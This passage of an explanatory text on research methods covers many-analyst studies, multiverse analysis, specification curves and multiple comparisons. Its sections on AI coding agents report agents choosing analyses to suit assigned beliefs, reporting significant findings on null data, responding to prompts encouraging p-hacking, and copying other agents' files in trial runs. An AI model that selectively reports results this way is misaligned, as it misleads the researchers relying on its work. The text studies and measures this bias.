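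Each analyst should report one main estimate, with a standard error and in the same units as the others. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* searched for many-analyst studies in the social sciences to combine, but could use only three of the eight it found. It excluded one study because the teams had reported several results for the same hypothesis without making clear which was the main one.

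Other researchers should then rate the analyses, preferably without seeing the results, since a surprising result can make a sound method look suspicious. These ratings can still miss problems. In the project by Aczel and colleagues, the raters read a description of each analysis but didn't check the code. Organizers can also ask the analysts how suitable they think the data are, because an analyst may find a significant effect and still think the study was a poor test of the claim. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* provides 18 questions that organizers could use.

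If the analysts are reanalyzing a published study, the organizers must also decide whether to show them the article. Reading it may lead them to copy the original method, but without it they may misunderstand the claim. Aczel and colleagues provided the full article because they considered misunderstanding the greater danger.

### One hundred published claims

Aczel and colleagues ran this project as part of SCORE, the same program that tested whether published claims replicate in new data. They chose 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and gave one claim from each to at least five analysts. In total, 457 analysts completed 504 reanalyses.

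| Agreement with the original study | Share of reanalyses | Share of studies in which every reanalysis agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 (Cohen's d) | 34% | 5% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 57% | 23% |
| Same conclusion | 74% | 34% |

A tolerance of 0.05 is strict. In the flashcard study it would be half a point on the test, or a quarter of the standard error. A tolerance of 0.20 would be 2 points, or one standard error. Even with this wider tolerance, 43% of the reanalyses fell outside the range.

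The analysts agreed more often about conclusions. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% pointed to an effect in the opposite direction. More than half of the analysts reached the original conclusion in 80% of the studies, and all five did in 34%. If every reanalysis had the same independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree in only about 22% of studies (0.74⁵), so some claims held up to reanalysis better than others.

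The 24% is not an estimate of how many published claims are false. Aczel and colleagues selected only statistically significant claims, so borderline results could lose significance on reanalysis, but there were no nonsignificant results that could gain it. The original researchers may have chosen favorable analyses, and some of the new analysts may have made poor choices or wanted a different result.

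The median effect size also fell, from 0.43 in the original studies to 0.35 in the reanalyses, a drop of about a fifth. The drop was 60% when SCORE researchers replicated claims, mostly from other papers, in new or independent data. A reanalysis can undo a favorable choice of specification, but it keeps the original sample. If that sample happened to exaggerate the effect, most reasonable analyses of it will too.

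All analysts agreed with the original conclusion in nearly half of the experimental studies but in less than a third of the observational ones. This makes sense, because someone who analyzes an experiment usually has fewer variables to choose among. Neither larger samples nor greater statistical expertise seemed to help, though the analysts rated their own expertise and most rated it highly.

The results probably make the literature look somewhat more reliable than it is. Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they couldn't obtain, and studies whose original results SCORE had tried and failed to reproduce with the original method. Five analysts are also too few to find every reasonable answer.

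### Immigration and support for social programs

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. The data came from an international survey on whether the government should provide things like jobs, health care and pensions. Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then designed its own analysis.

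The teams' estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. Breznau and colleagues recorded the decisions behind each model, but those decisions explained very little of the variation. The researchers concluded that a "hidden universe of uncertainty" remained.

Before the analysis began, the organizers had also asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be relaxed or made tougher. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the answers to classify 31 teams as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration and the rest of the 71 they studied as moderate. The average estimate was 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for the moderate ones and −0.019 for the anti-immigration ones. The gap of 0.033 between the pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085 (p = .008) after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for team size and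 the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience.

Combinations of five decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap. Three of those decisions were whether to measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or a flow (net migration per year), which countries to include, and which survey years to include. In 2022, Breznau and colleagues had found no effect of researchers' views, but they had adjusted for the specifications the teams chose. In effect, they compared teams with different politics that made the same choices, which would hide any influence that works through those choices.

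Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) challenge the result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They object that the way Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines effectively removed four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. A team alone in its category has no other to be compared with, so it adds nothing to the estimate. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the categories to include these teams, the effect of ideology was no longer significant. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny any coding error and see no reason to correct their conclusions.

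Borjas and Breznau found an effect of political views on teams' findings, with p < .10 in 88% of 883 models. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of 84 models. Both figures depend on which specifications each pair chose to include. The effect is clear only in models that adjust for discipline. Borjas and Breznau have a reason to adjust for it, since disciplines differ in their methods and perhaps in their politics. But only nine teams were anti-immigration, and the result depends on how four teams are classified, so this is weak evidence that political views changed the findings. Borjas and Breznau call it exploratory.

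### AI agents with opposing beliefs

Studies with human analysts take a lot of work, about 27 person-years in the case of the finance study. Gao and Xiao repeated that study's design with 150 AI agents, using data about one stock-market fund. This took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. Each agent is a language model that writes and runs code, then uses the results to choose what to try next. Researchers can also assign beliefs to agents at random, which they can't do with people.

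In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used the immigration data and three other data sets, on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. They wrote two opposing personas for each question. Each agent read a short paragraph stating its belief and an instruction to analyze the data rigorously. It then tried ten specifications in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 as its final report. Twenty agents worked with each persona on each question.

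On immigration, the average estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 0.020. Human teams with opposing views differed by 0.028 in the comparison that Miao and colleagues used, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap. Given the dispute over the human data, this is better evidence about the agents than about people. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained, which must have come from the agents' choices.

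In the logs, the two groups' results were almost identical in the first round, diverged as the agents explored, and diverged further when they chose which result to report. When simple models gave negative estimates, an anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. A pro-immigration agent attributed similar estimates to differences between countries, and adjusted for those next. Either response is defensible, but each agent found a reason to do what suited its belief.

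An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the results above include only those. Miao and colleagues also showed 40 of the reports to people with PhD-level statistical training, and 31 of them got a pass from at least two of the three reviewers. The human reviewers agreed with one another only modestly, so a pass isn't strong evidence of quality. They also read only a summary of the final specification, about as detailed as an article's description, and couldn't see the other 99 specifications.

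### Locating a result among the possible analyses

To make this kind of selection visible, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value. Whereas a p-value compares a result with those from other samples, the m-value keeps the data fixed and measures how often other acceptable analyses would give a result at least as extreme. If T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones, the m-value of a reported result t is:

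m(t) = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t) and Pr(T ≥ t)

Suppose there are 1,000 acceptable analyses and 20 of them give a result at least as high as the published one. The m-value is then 2 × 20/1,000, or 0.04. If researchers reported typical analyses, about 5% of published results would have an m-value below 0.05.

Nobody can list every acceptable analysis, so Miao and colleagues use agents to collect a sample. Agents with opposing and neutral personas try many specifications, and a reviewer removes the flawed ones. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 specifications and cost about $100. The middle 95% of the estimates ranged from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above, so acceptable analyses of the same data included significant effects in both directions.

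Of the human teams' results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. The share was 40% among their significant results, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. However, about a fifth of the human specifications used methods that the agents never tried, which may explain part of the excess. If agents explore a narrower range of methods than people do, ordinary human analyses will look extreme.

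A low m-value also doesn't show that a result is wrong. If most analysts overlook an important adjustment and only a few make it, their results may all be in the tail. The m-value is most useful as a reason to ask the researchers why they chose their analysis when most others give a weaker result.

### Correcting a p-value by rerunning the agent

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The finding was significant in 54% to 98% of cases, depending on the agent, when it should have been about 5%. The request encourages agents to search for a significant result, so these are not error rates for an agent with a fixed plan.

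Agents have one advantage over human researchers, who can't forget the data and start again. After an agent has reported an analysis, Gunsilius and colleagues reset it and run it again with the same instructions on many subsamples of the data. They also run the code of the reported analysis on each subsample, to see how favorable its p-value would be there. They can then compare two frequencies:

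λ = Pr(agent chooses the analysis, given a p-value at least as favorable as the original) / Pr(agent chooses the analysis)

If there is no effect, a fixed analysis gives a p-value of p or lower with probability p. By Bayes' rule, such p-values are λ times as common among the data sets on which the agent chooses that analysis, where λ is called the selection multiplier. The corrected p-value is therefore λ times the reported one. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whatever the p-value, λ is 1 and the reported p-value needs no correction.

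The researcher who tests men or women, whichever shows the wider gap, is a simple example. If the treatment does nothing, this researcher chooses the women half the time. When the women's p-value is .05 or lower, their gap is the wider one 97.5% of the time. The multiplier is therefore 0.975/0.5, or 1.95, and a reported p-value of .05 becomes .0975. This matches the 9.75% false-positive rate we calculated earlier.

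In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. Gunsilius and colleagues also tried it on real data. With data from a well-known minimum-wage study, one agent was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favorable, while another consistently chose the same specification. With the immigration data, an agent that explicitly tried to restrain its search still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. At that rate, the correction would raise a p-value of .03 to about .07.

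The method requires the researcher to write the instructions before seeing any results. If the researcher reads the agent's first answer and then asks for a different outcome, rerunning the agent won't reproduce that choice. The agent must also choose consistently and describe its analysis accurately.

### Smaller effects of prompts

Other experiments found that a stated belief alone makes less difference. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on the immigration question. Giving them an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their average estimates or their conclusions. When both were told to look for findings that support the hypothesis, Claude Code went from supporting it in 10% of runs to 90%. Its estimates hardly changed, but it had left out the rule for turning them into a conclusion.

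Bertran and colleagues had AI agents run nearly 5,000 analyses, using four language models and three data sets. Telling the agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect on how often they supported it. Switching from the most skeptical prompt to one that openly encouraged p-hacking had a much larger effect, of 34 to 66 percentage points.

Differences in how agents reported their results may explain some of the disagreement with Miao and colleagues, whose agents had to pick one result out of 100. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the statistical models that an agent reported, which leaves less room for selection. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments also used different language models and prompts, and Bertran and colleagues also asked for a single estimate.

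Reviewers may catch more problems if they can see how an agent reached its result. The AI auditor that Bertran and colleagues used had the full record of each run. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs with neutral or belief-only prompts, but more than half of runs where the prompt told the agent to seek confirmation. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, reviewers saw only summaries, and analyses from agents with opposing personas passed review at similar rates.

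It is also unclear whether agents can stand in for a varied group of people. Gao and Xiao found that their agents disagreed over a narrower range of methods than the human finance teams had. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Codex matched the variety of human methods and that Claude Code tried nearly three times as many specifications per run as Codex. Even so, 77% of Claude Code's estimates did not differ significantly from zero, compared with 59% in a sample of the human teams.

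Agreement among agents can also be misleading. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written reviews from other AI systems barely changed the spread of results. The spread shrank sharply after the agents read the five top-rated reports, but largely because the agents copied those reports. In trial runs, some agents had found and copied other agents' files, so the final experiment kept each agent isolated.

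### Vague questions and poor analyses

Analysts can disagree because they interpret the question differently, rather than because the facts are uncertain. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalyzed the soccer data and concluded that this was the main reason the 29 teams' results differed, since the question they were given was unclear. When the quantity to estimate was defined precisely and a causal theory guided the analysis, the results varied only within a narrow range.

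Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes a similar objection to the immigration study. Its teams could choose among at least two measures of immigration and six measures of support for social programs, so they were testing several hypotheses. A recent wave of arrivals could easily affect attitudes differently from a large population that has lived in a country for decades. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they were imitating a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. This is a fair defense of the design, but it means the spread is mostly informative about claims as loose as "immigration reduces support for social programs", and a more precise claim might have a much clearer answer.

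In Gao and Xiao's experiment, agents estimated how fast trading in the fund had grown, and the middle half of their estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Almost all of that range came from whether an agent measured trading in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, that range was at most 0.25 points. When a fund's price rises, trading can grow in dollars while it shrinks in shares, so both groups could be right.

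A precise question doesn't always produce agreement, though. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance, but even the runs that passed the audit gave both positive and negative estimates on a question about television news and political views. The analysts in SCORE were told to make their estimates comparable with the original, but only a third came within 0.05 of it.

Poor analyses may also cause disagreement, but the evidence is mixed. In SCORE, analyses that peers rated high in quality agreed with the original conclusions slightly less often than those rated medium. In the immigration study, teams with moderate views received better ratings than teams with strong views in either direction. Borjas and Breznau point out that the raters may have preferred conventional designs, which tended to give the null result that every team had started from.

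To interpret a spread of results, it helps to group the analyses by the quantity they estimate and remove any with a clear error, ideally before looking at the results. The disagreement that remains within a group is uncertainty that is not included in a single article's standard error. Several analysts may all overlook the same reasonable choice, so a team can also run every reasonable specification itself, which is called a multiverse analysis.

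## Running and reporting every reasonable analysis

A multiverse analysis is appropriate only for choices that don't change the research question. In the flashcard study, a researcher who tries three rules for outliers is still asking whether flashcards raise scores on one particular test, so the three results should roughly agree. A researcher who compares the groups on the next-day test, the four-week test and hours of study is asking three questions. Those results can differ and all be correct, but each comparison adds another chance of a false positive, so the researcher needs to correct for multiple comparisons or use a model that estimates all the effects together.

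### The menstrual cycle study

Durante and colleagues, who defined fertile days differently from Beall and Tracy, ran two surveys, one of 275 women and one of 502. In both, they asked about religious belief, relationships and the dates of recent periods. In the second, they also asked about political attitudes, whether the women would vote for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, and which candidate they would donate to.

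They reported that on fertile days, single women were less religious and leaned more towards Obama, while women in relationships were more religious and leaned more towards Romney. The p-value for this reversal was .012 for religious belief in the first survey and .004 in the second. It was .001 for social attitudes, .004 for votes and .002 for donations. Only attitudes to taxes and spending showed no significant reversal. These five significant results, including one that repeated an earlier finding, look like solid evidence.

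In 2016, Gelman and three researchers at KU Leuven used these data to demonstrate multiverse analysis. They first listed the decisions needed to turn the raw answers into a data set ready for testing. In each row of the table, the first option is the one used in the published article.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle to compare | 7–14 with 17–25; 6–14 with 17–27; 9–17 with 18–25; 8–14 with all other days; 9–17 with all other days |
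| How to predict the next period | From the length of the last cycle; from the length the woman calls typical; from the date she expects (second survey only) |
| How to classify women who are dating | As single; as in a relationship; leave them out |
| What to do about irregular cycles | Keep everyone; drop women whose last cycle was outside 25–35 days; drop women whose typical cycle is outside that range |
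| What to do about uncertain dates | Keep everyone; drop women who were unsure of either date |

The next step is to justify the options. All five definitions of fertile days came from articles that Durante had coauthored, so the original researchers would find it hard to call any of them unreasonable.

Some reasonable options make no sense together. For example, an analysis that uses the length of a woman's last cycle to predict her next period shouldn't use her typical cycle length to decide whether she is irregular. The first survey allows 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, and removing 60 inconsistent ones leaves 120 data sets. The second allows 270, and removing 60 leaves 210. The four researchers then ran the original test on each data set.

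| Outcome | Published p-value | Data sets | Share with p < .05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief, first survey | .012 | 120 | 6% |
| Religious belief, second survey | .004 | 210 | 42% |
| Taxes and spending | Not significant | 210 | 8% |
| Social attitudes | .001 | 210 | 49% |
| Voting | .004 | 210 | 46% |
| Donations | .002 | 210 | 57% |

For religious belief in the first survey, only 7 of the 120 data sets gave a significant result, including the one used in the published analysis. About half of the data sets supported each of the other positive findings, so those findings depended on choices that nobody had defended.

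### Finding the decisions that matter

A histogram of p-values shows how fragile a result is but not why, so the reanalysis also displayed them in a grid, with one cell for each combination of options. For social attitudes, the grid showed that significance depended mostly on how one answer to a survey question was classified. Women could describe themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner", which fits both a woman on her third date and one who has been with someone for years. The result was significant in nearly all of the 70 data sets when these women counted as single, and in none when they counted as being in a relationship. For voting and donations, no single decision explained the pattern.

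Researchers can use this to see what to fix. Clearer answer options about relationships would have cut the number of reasonable data sets from 120 to 40 in the first survey and from 210 to 70 in the second. Hormone tests could replace the guesswork about fertile days. A preregistered plan would have prevented the researchers from choosing among the options after seeing the results, but the choice would have been just as arbitrary.

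Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, that appearing in more specifications does not make a result more likely to be true, because its frequency depends on which options the researchers listed. The 49% in the table therefore does not mean that there is about an even chance that fertility affects social attitudes. If the reanalysis had not included the option of counting dating women as being in a relationship, that share would have been nearly three-quarters, with the same women and the same answers. Readers who have a view about how to classify these women should look at that part of the grid and ignore the total.

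### Specification curves

A grid becomes hard to read with hundreds of specifications. A specification curve instead plots the estimates in order from lowest to highest. Marks below each estimate show which options produced it, so if all the high estimates share an option, its marks bunch together at that end.

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) include a specification only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. For example, log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) are two versions of the same choice and should count once.

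Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. The journal that published the claim had already printed four critical letters, each with its own preferred analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions: which storms to include, how to measure femininity, what to adjust for, which type of regression to use, and whether the effect should depend on the storm's severity. For instance, the original researchers had dropped the two deadliest hurricanes, but they could have kept both, or also dropped storms that caused extreme damage.

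These decisions produced 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Of the estimates, 1,704 (99%) were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that the journal could have printed nearly 1,700 letters reporting a nonsignificant effect and 37 replies reporting a significant one.

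### Testing the whole curve

The 1,704 estimates in the predicted direction sound like strong support, but they come from the same storms. If deadly storms happened to have feminine names, nearly every specification would show it. To judge the curve as a whole, we need to know what curves look like when there is no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues find out in four steps:

1. Choose a number that summarizes the curve, such as how many estimates are significant in the direction that most of them share.
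2. Shuffle the names among the hurricanes. This removes any real connection between names and deaths but leaves everything else in the data as it was.
3. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and calculate the same number.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, and count how often the shuffled data give a number at least as extreme as the real one.

Of 500 shuffled data sets, 425 had at least as many significant results as the real data (37), so the p-value for the whole curve is .85. The real curve looks like one from data with no effect. The median estimate (p = .46) and the share of estimates in the predicted direction (p = .16) lead to the same conclusion.

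The test can also support a finding. In one experiment, researchers answered job advertisements with invented résumés that had either distinctively Black names or other names. Simonsohn and colleagues analyzed the data using 90 specifications, and résumés with Black names received fewer calls in all 90. The difference was significant in 85. The median gap was 3.1 percentage points, larger than in any of the 500 shuffled data sets (p < .002).

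But even complete agreement on the direction of an effect can be weak evidence. All 90 estimates had the same sign, yet the p-value for that agreement was .125. Because Simonsohn and colleagues count ties as half, this means that all 90 estimates also agreed in about a quarter of the shuffled data sets.

The same experiment had led to a second claim, that applicants with Black names gained less from a better résumé. For this claim, the three summaries give different p-values: .03 for the median estimate, .13 for the share of estimates in the predicted direction and .16 for the share that are significant. The plan should therefore name one summary in advance.

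Shuffling assumes that any hurricane could have received any name, which is not quite true. Atlantic hurricanes received only women's names from 1953 to 1978, so a hurricane's name depends partly on its year. In studies without random assignment, researchers can remove the estimated effect from the data and draw new samples from what remains. A small p-value from either method means the pattern is unlikely to arise by chance, but if every specification omits the same confounding factor, the whole curve will be wrong in the same way.

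The joint test also has a different purpose from the m-value, which shows where one reported result falls among the acceptable analyses. A finding can pass the joint test even if the published estimate is among the highest on the curve.

### How a multiverse can bury a real effect

Adding specifications can make an analysis's answer worse, even as it makes the analysis look more thorough. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that researchers often treat analysis options as interchangeable when some are clearly better. Both psychologists had a stake in the matter, since critics had used a multiverse analysis to dispute their findings about the menstrual cycle and women's preferences in men's bodies, but their argument doesn't depend on that dispute.

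Suppose an analysis involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is better for each decision. Only one of the 32 possible specifications then uses the better option every time. With three options per decision, only one in 243 (0.4%) uses the best option throughout. The median result across all specifications therefore mostly reflects analyses that nobody should have run, because they include at least one inferior option.

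Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation increases depression, with a true direct effect of 0.20 in standard units. Four blood markers measure inflammation, three of them moderately well and one badly. The data also include age, pain, fatigue and a genetic risk factor. A researcher can measure inflammation in 19 ways, adjust for 16 different sets of other variables and treat outliers in four ways. Combining these options mechanically gives 1,216 specifications.

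Del Giudice and Gangestad then evaluated each decision. A combination of several markers is more accurate than any single one. The analysis should adjust for age, because age affects both inflammation and depression. It should also adjust for pain, because the question was about the direct effect of inflammation on depression, and inflammation also causes depression through pain. Some rule for outliers is better than none, but the three common rules are equally good. This leaves two combinations of markers and three outlier rules, or six specifications.

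Whether to adjust for fatigue is harder to decide. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, and adjusting for it means comparing equally tired people. A tired person with little inflammation must be tired for another reason, and depression is a likely one. Among equally tired people, low inflammation therefore goes with more depression, which hides the real effect. But if fatigue instead causes depression, adjusting for it would be right. Since a real researcher might not know which is true, Del Giudice and Gangestad ran the six specifications both ways.

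| Specifications | Number | Range of estimates | Median | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 1,216 | −0.16 to 0.25 | 0.01 | 27%, in both directions |
| Justified, not adjusting for fatigue | 6 | 0.14 to 0.16 | 0.15 | All |
| Justified, adjusting for fatigue | 6 | −0.04 to 0.01 | −0.02 | None |

A reader of the first row would conclude that inflammation has no effect on depression. The estimate in the second row is slightly below the true effect of 0.20 because the markers are imperfect.

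This example shows convincingly that the median of a large multiverse can mislead, but less convincingly that careful pruning finds the right answer. The two sets of six disagree completely, and both theories about fatigue predict the same pattern of associations, so these data can't settle which set is right. Pruning does make it clear to the researcher that the conclusion depends on how fatigue and depression are related, and hardly at all on outliers or the exact combination of markers. Del Giudice and Gangestad accept that most researchers would also spot the role of fatigue on a specification curve of all 1,216 results. The danger comes mainly from reducing such a curve to its median or to the share of results that are significant.

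### Which options are interchangeable

Del Giudice and Gangestad describe three ways in which two reasonable-looking options can fail to be equivalent.

One analysis may measure a concept better than another. Orben and Przybylski's study of teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology used more than 15,000 measures built from parts of questionnaires. One full questionnaire has 25 items and a reliability of about .80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in its scores is signal and the rest is noise. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single item from it has a reliability of .14. Analyses with such noisy measures will tend to find weak effects even if the real effect is strong.

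The options may also estimate different effects, as when one analysis adjusts for fatigue and another does not, or they may differ in precision. In a study of social class and generosity, for example, different rules for excluding participants left samples of 114 to 300 people.

The menstrual cycle data have some of these problems too. The published analysis of the first survey used only 163 of the 275 women, because the others were on days that counted as neither fertile nor infertile. Two of the alternative definitions compare the fertile days with all other days. This keeps many more women, which increases power, but puts some who are close to ovulation in the low-fertility group, which reduces it. Someone defending the original finding could therefore reasonably object to giving all five definitions equal weight. But that objection would be enough to defend the first survey's result on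 religious belief only if nearly all of the 113 data sets without a significant result were worse than the seven with one.

Short and colleagues turn this objection into a procedure with two judgments. Researchers first ask whether each analysis is defensible, meaning a reviewer could accept it if it were the only one in the article. They then ask whether the defensible analyses are equivalent for their purpose. In a memory test, for example, researchers can score people by their share of correct answers, or by a measure called d′ that corrects for a tendency to say yes. Journals publish both, but the two scores measure different things.

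Equivalent analyses belong in one multiverse. Researchers should leave out analyses that are clearly worse and put those that answer a different question in a separate multiverse. When nobody knows whether two options are equivalent, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend showing the results separately and calling the analysis exploratory.

How many analyses to exclude depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know why published studies disagree should include every method that the field uses, good or bad. Someone who wants to know whether a particular effect is real should include only equivalent methods.

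Researchers disagree most about which variables to adjust for. Some treat this as a decision like any other, especially with observational data. Del Giudice and Gangestad object that adjusting for a different variable usually changes the question. Simonsohn and colleagues largely agree, although their hurricane analysis included several sets of adjustments. Short and colleagues suggest separate multiverses when the aim is to test a single effect. This seems the safest course, since readers can always combine the results themselves but couldn't easily separate them if they were reported together.

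Pruning specifications from a multiverse analysis gives researchers back some of the freedom that the analysis was meant to remove. A researcher who dislikes half of the results can probably find a reason why those specifications are not equivalent to the rest. The best protection is to judge the options without looking at the effect. In the simulation, the bad blood marker correlated only .06 to .08 with the other three, which is a reason to suspect it however it relates to depression. Short and colleagues warn against ranking analyses by effect size, because a biased method can produce a larger effect than an accurate one. They also recommend preregistering the list of options, including the rejected ones and the reasons for rejecting them.

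Agreement between specifications can also mislead. If three rules for outliers all remove the same two people, the three data sets are identical, so getting the same result from each adds no evidence. Short and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how similar the data sets are.

### Testing several effects in one data set

The usual corrections for multiple comparisons are meant for separate claims, so they don't suit a multiverse, whose specifications overlap too much. With 210 versions of one test, the strictest correction would require a p-value below .00024, as if the researcher had made 210 separate claims.

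Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, compare the main methods on data from the Infant Health and Development Program. This experiment provided home visits and high-quality child care for premature babies with low birth weights at eight sites. The children and the way staff ran the program varied between sites, so a natural question is where the program raised test scores, and answering it takes eight tests. If the program had no effect at any site and the tests were independent, there would be a 34% chance of at least one significant result.

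The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives .05/8, or .00625. This keeps the chance of even one false positive among the eight tests at or below 5%. It also reduces power, because a real effect must meet a much stricter threshold.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, so a few mistakes are acceptable if there are many real discoveries. The standard method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With eight tests, the smallest has a threshold of .00625, the second .0125, the third .01875, and so on up to .05 for the largest. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then counts it and all smaller ones as significant.

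| Method | What it limits to 5% | Significant sites |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | The chance of a false positive in each test | 7 |
| False discovery rate | The expected share of false positives among significant results | 6 |
| Bonferroni | The chance of any false positive among the eight tests | 5 |

These counts imply that the methods disagree about the sites with the sixth- and seventh-smallest p-values. The seventh p-value must be between .04375 and .05, since it is significant without a correction but fails its threshold in the false discovery method. The sixth must be between .00625 and .0375. Each row uses the same evidence from these two sites but a different rule for calling it significant.

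The Bonferroni correction suits a study in which a single false claim would do serious harm. Controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense in a search through thousands of genes, where researchers expect some real effects and will retest the promising ones.

Neither method changes the estimates, and a stricter threshold makes significant results exaggerate the true effect more. When the true effect is as large as the standard error, an estimate has to be about twice the true effect to be significant without a correction, and 2.7 times the true effect with the Bonferroni threshold for eight tests.

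### Partial pooling

Partial pooling changes the estimates themselves. It treats the eight sites as related, so the results at seven of them inform the estimate for the eighth. Each site's estimate moves towards the average of all the sites, and less precise estimates move further. When Gelman and colleagues cut the sample at one site from 138 children to 30, the pooled estimate for that site changed considerably, because it now depended more on data from the other seven.

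For a group with estimate y and standard error s, the formula is:

pooled estimate = (μ/τ² + y/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

Here μ is the average effect across groups, and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true effects. The formula gives a weighted average of μ and y. If the groups are nearly alike, τ is small and the estimate moves most of the way to μ. If they differ a lot, the estimate stays close to y.

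Another of their examples has convenient numbers. Eight high schools in New Jersey each ran an experiment on coaching for the SAT, the American college admission test. At School A, coaching seemed to add 28 points, with a standard error of 15. This was the largest estimate of the eight, and the others ranged from −3 to 18. The average effect is about 8 points, and 5 points is a plausible value for τ. The pooled estimate for School A is then:

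(8/25 + 28/225) / (1/25 + 1/225) = 10 points

School A's own result receives a tenth of the weight, so its estimate keeps only a tenth of its 20-point lead over the average. In practice μ and τ are also uncertain, and Gelman and colleagues report an estimate of 11 points from a full analysis that allows for this.

The drop from 28 to 11 is reasonable because the highest of eight noisy estimates is usually too high. A school official who reads only about School A would expect far too much from coaching.

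Pooling also makes significant differences between groups rarer. If two groups have the same standard error s, pooling multiplies the z-score of the difference between them by:

1 / √(1 + s²/τ²)

With s = 10 and τ = 5, this is 0.45. Because the difference shrinks more than its uncertainty does, a difference that was 2.5 standard errors from zero, and clearly significant, is now only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

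### The case for modeling everything together

Gelman and colleagues think the usual corrections address the wrong error. They rarely believe an effect in social science is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's direction wrong or its size badly wrong.

They simulated the coaching experiments 1,000 times with true effects that varied by 5 points between schools, and compared every pair of schools. Without a correction, 7% of the comparisons were significant, but only 63% of those had the right sign. With partial pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. Pooling also reduced the chance of at least one significant comparison in an experiment from 47% to 5%. When the true effects varied by 10 points, 3% of comparisons were significant with pooling, and 96% of those had the right sign.

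This ability to adjust to the data is the best argument for pooling. When Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores across American states, where the true differences are large compared with the chance errors, their model found more clear differences than a false discovery correction did. The correction applied a strict standard to the comparisons even though the data showed that most states really differ.

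The word "usually" in the title of Gelman and colleagues' paper allows for exceptions, such as a study reporting that 52% of the babies of very attractive parents were girls, compared with 44% for everyone else (p = .015). Gelman and colleagues count 20 comparisons that the researcher could plausibly have made with the same survey, using different groupings of attractiveness and different waves of data. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the significance threshold to .0025, so the finding is no longer statistically significant. They consider the correction sensible here because real differences in sex ratios are typically under one percentage point, so "no effect" is nearly true.

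### When pooling does not control errors

Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, tested whether pooling makes other corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. In their field, ecology, researchers often compare many species or habitats and have far more data on some than on others. The team simulated 201,600 data sets with 5, 10 or 20 groups, made some pairs of groups exactly equal, and counted how often a pooled model found a difference within at least one of these pairs.

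Stronger pooling made false differences rarer, as Gelman and colleagues had argued. But with weak or moderate pooling, the chance of at least one false difference could exceed 5%, even when the groups' sample sizes differed only slightly. Four examples based on real ecological data confirmed this.

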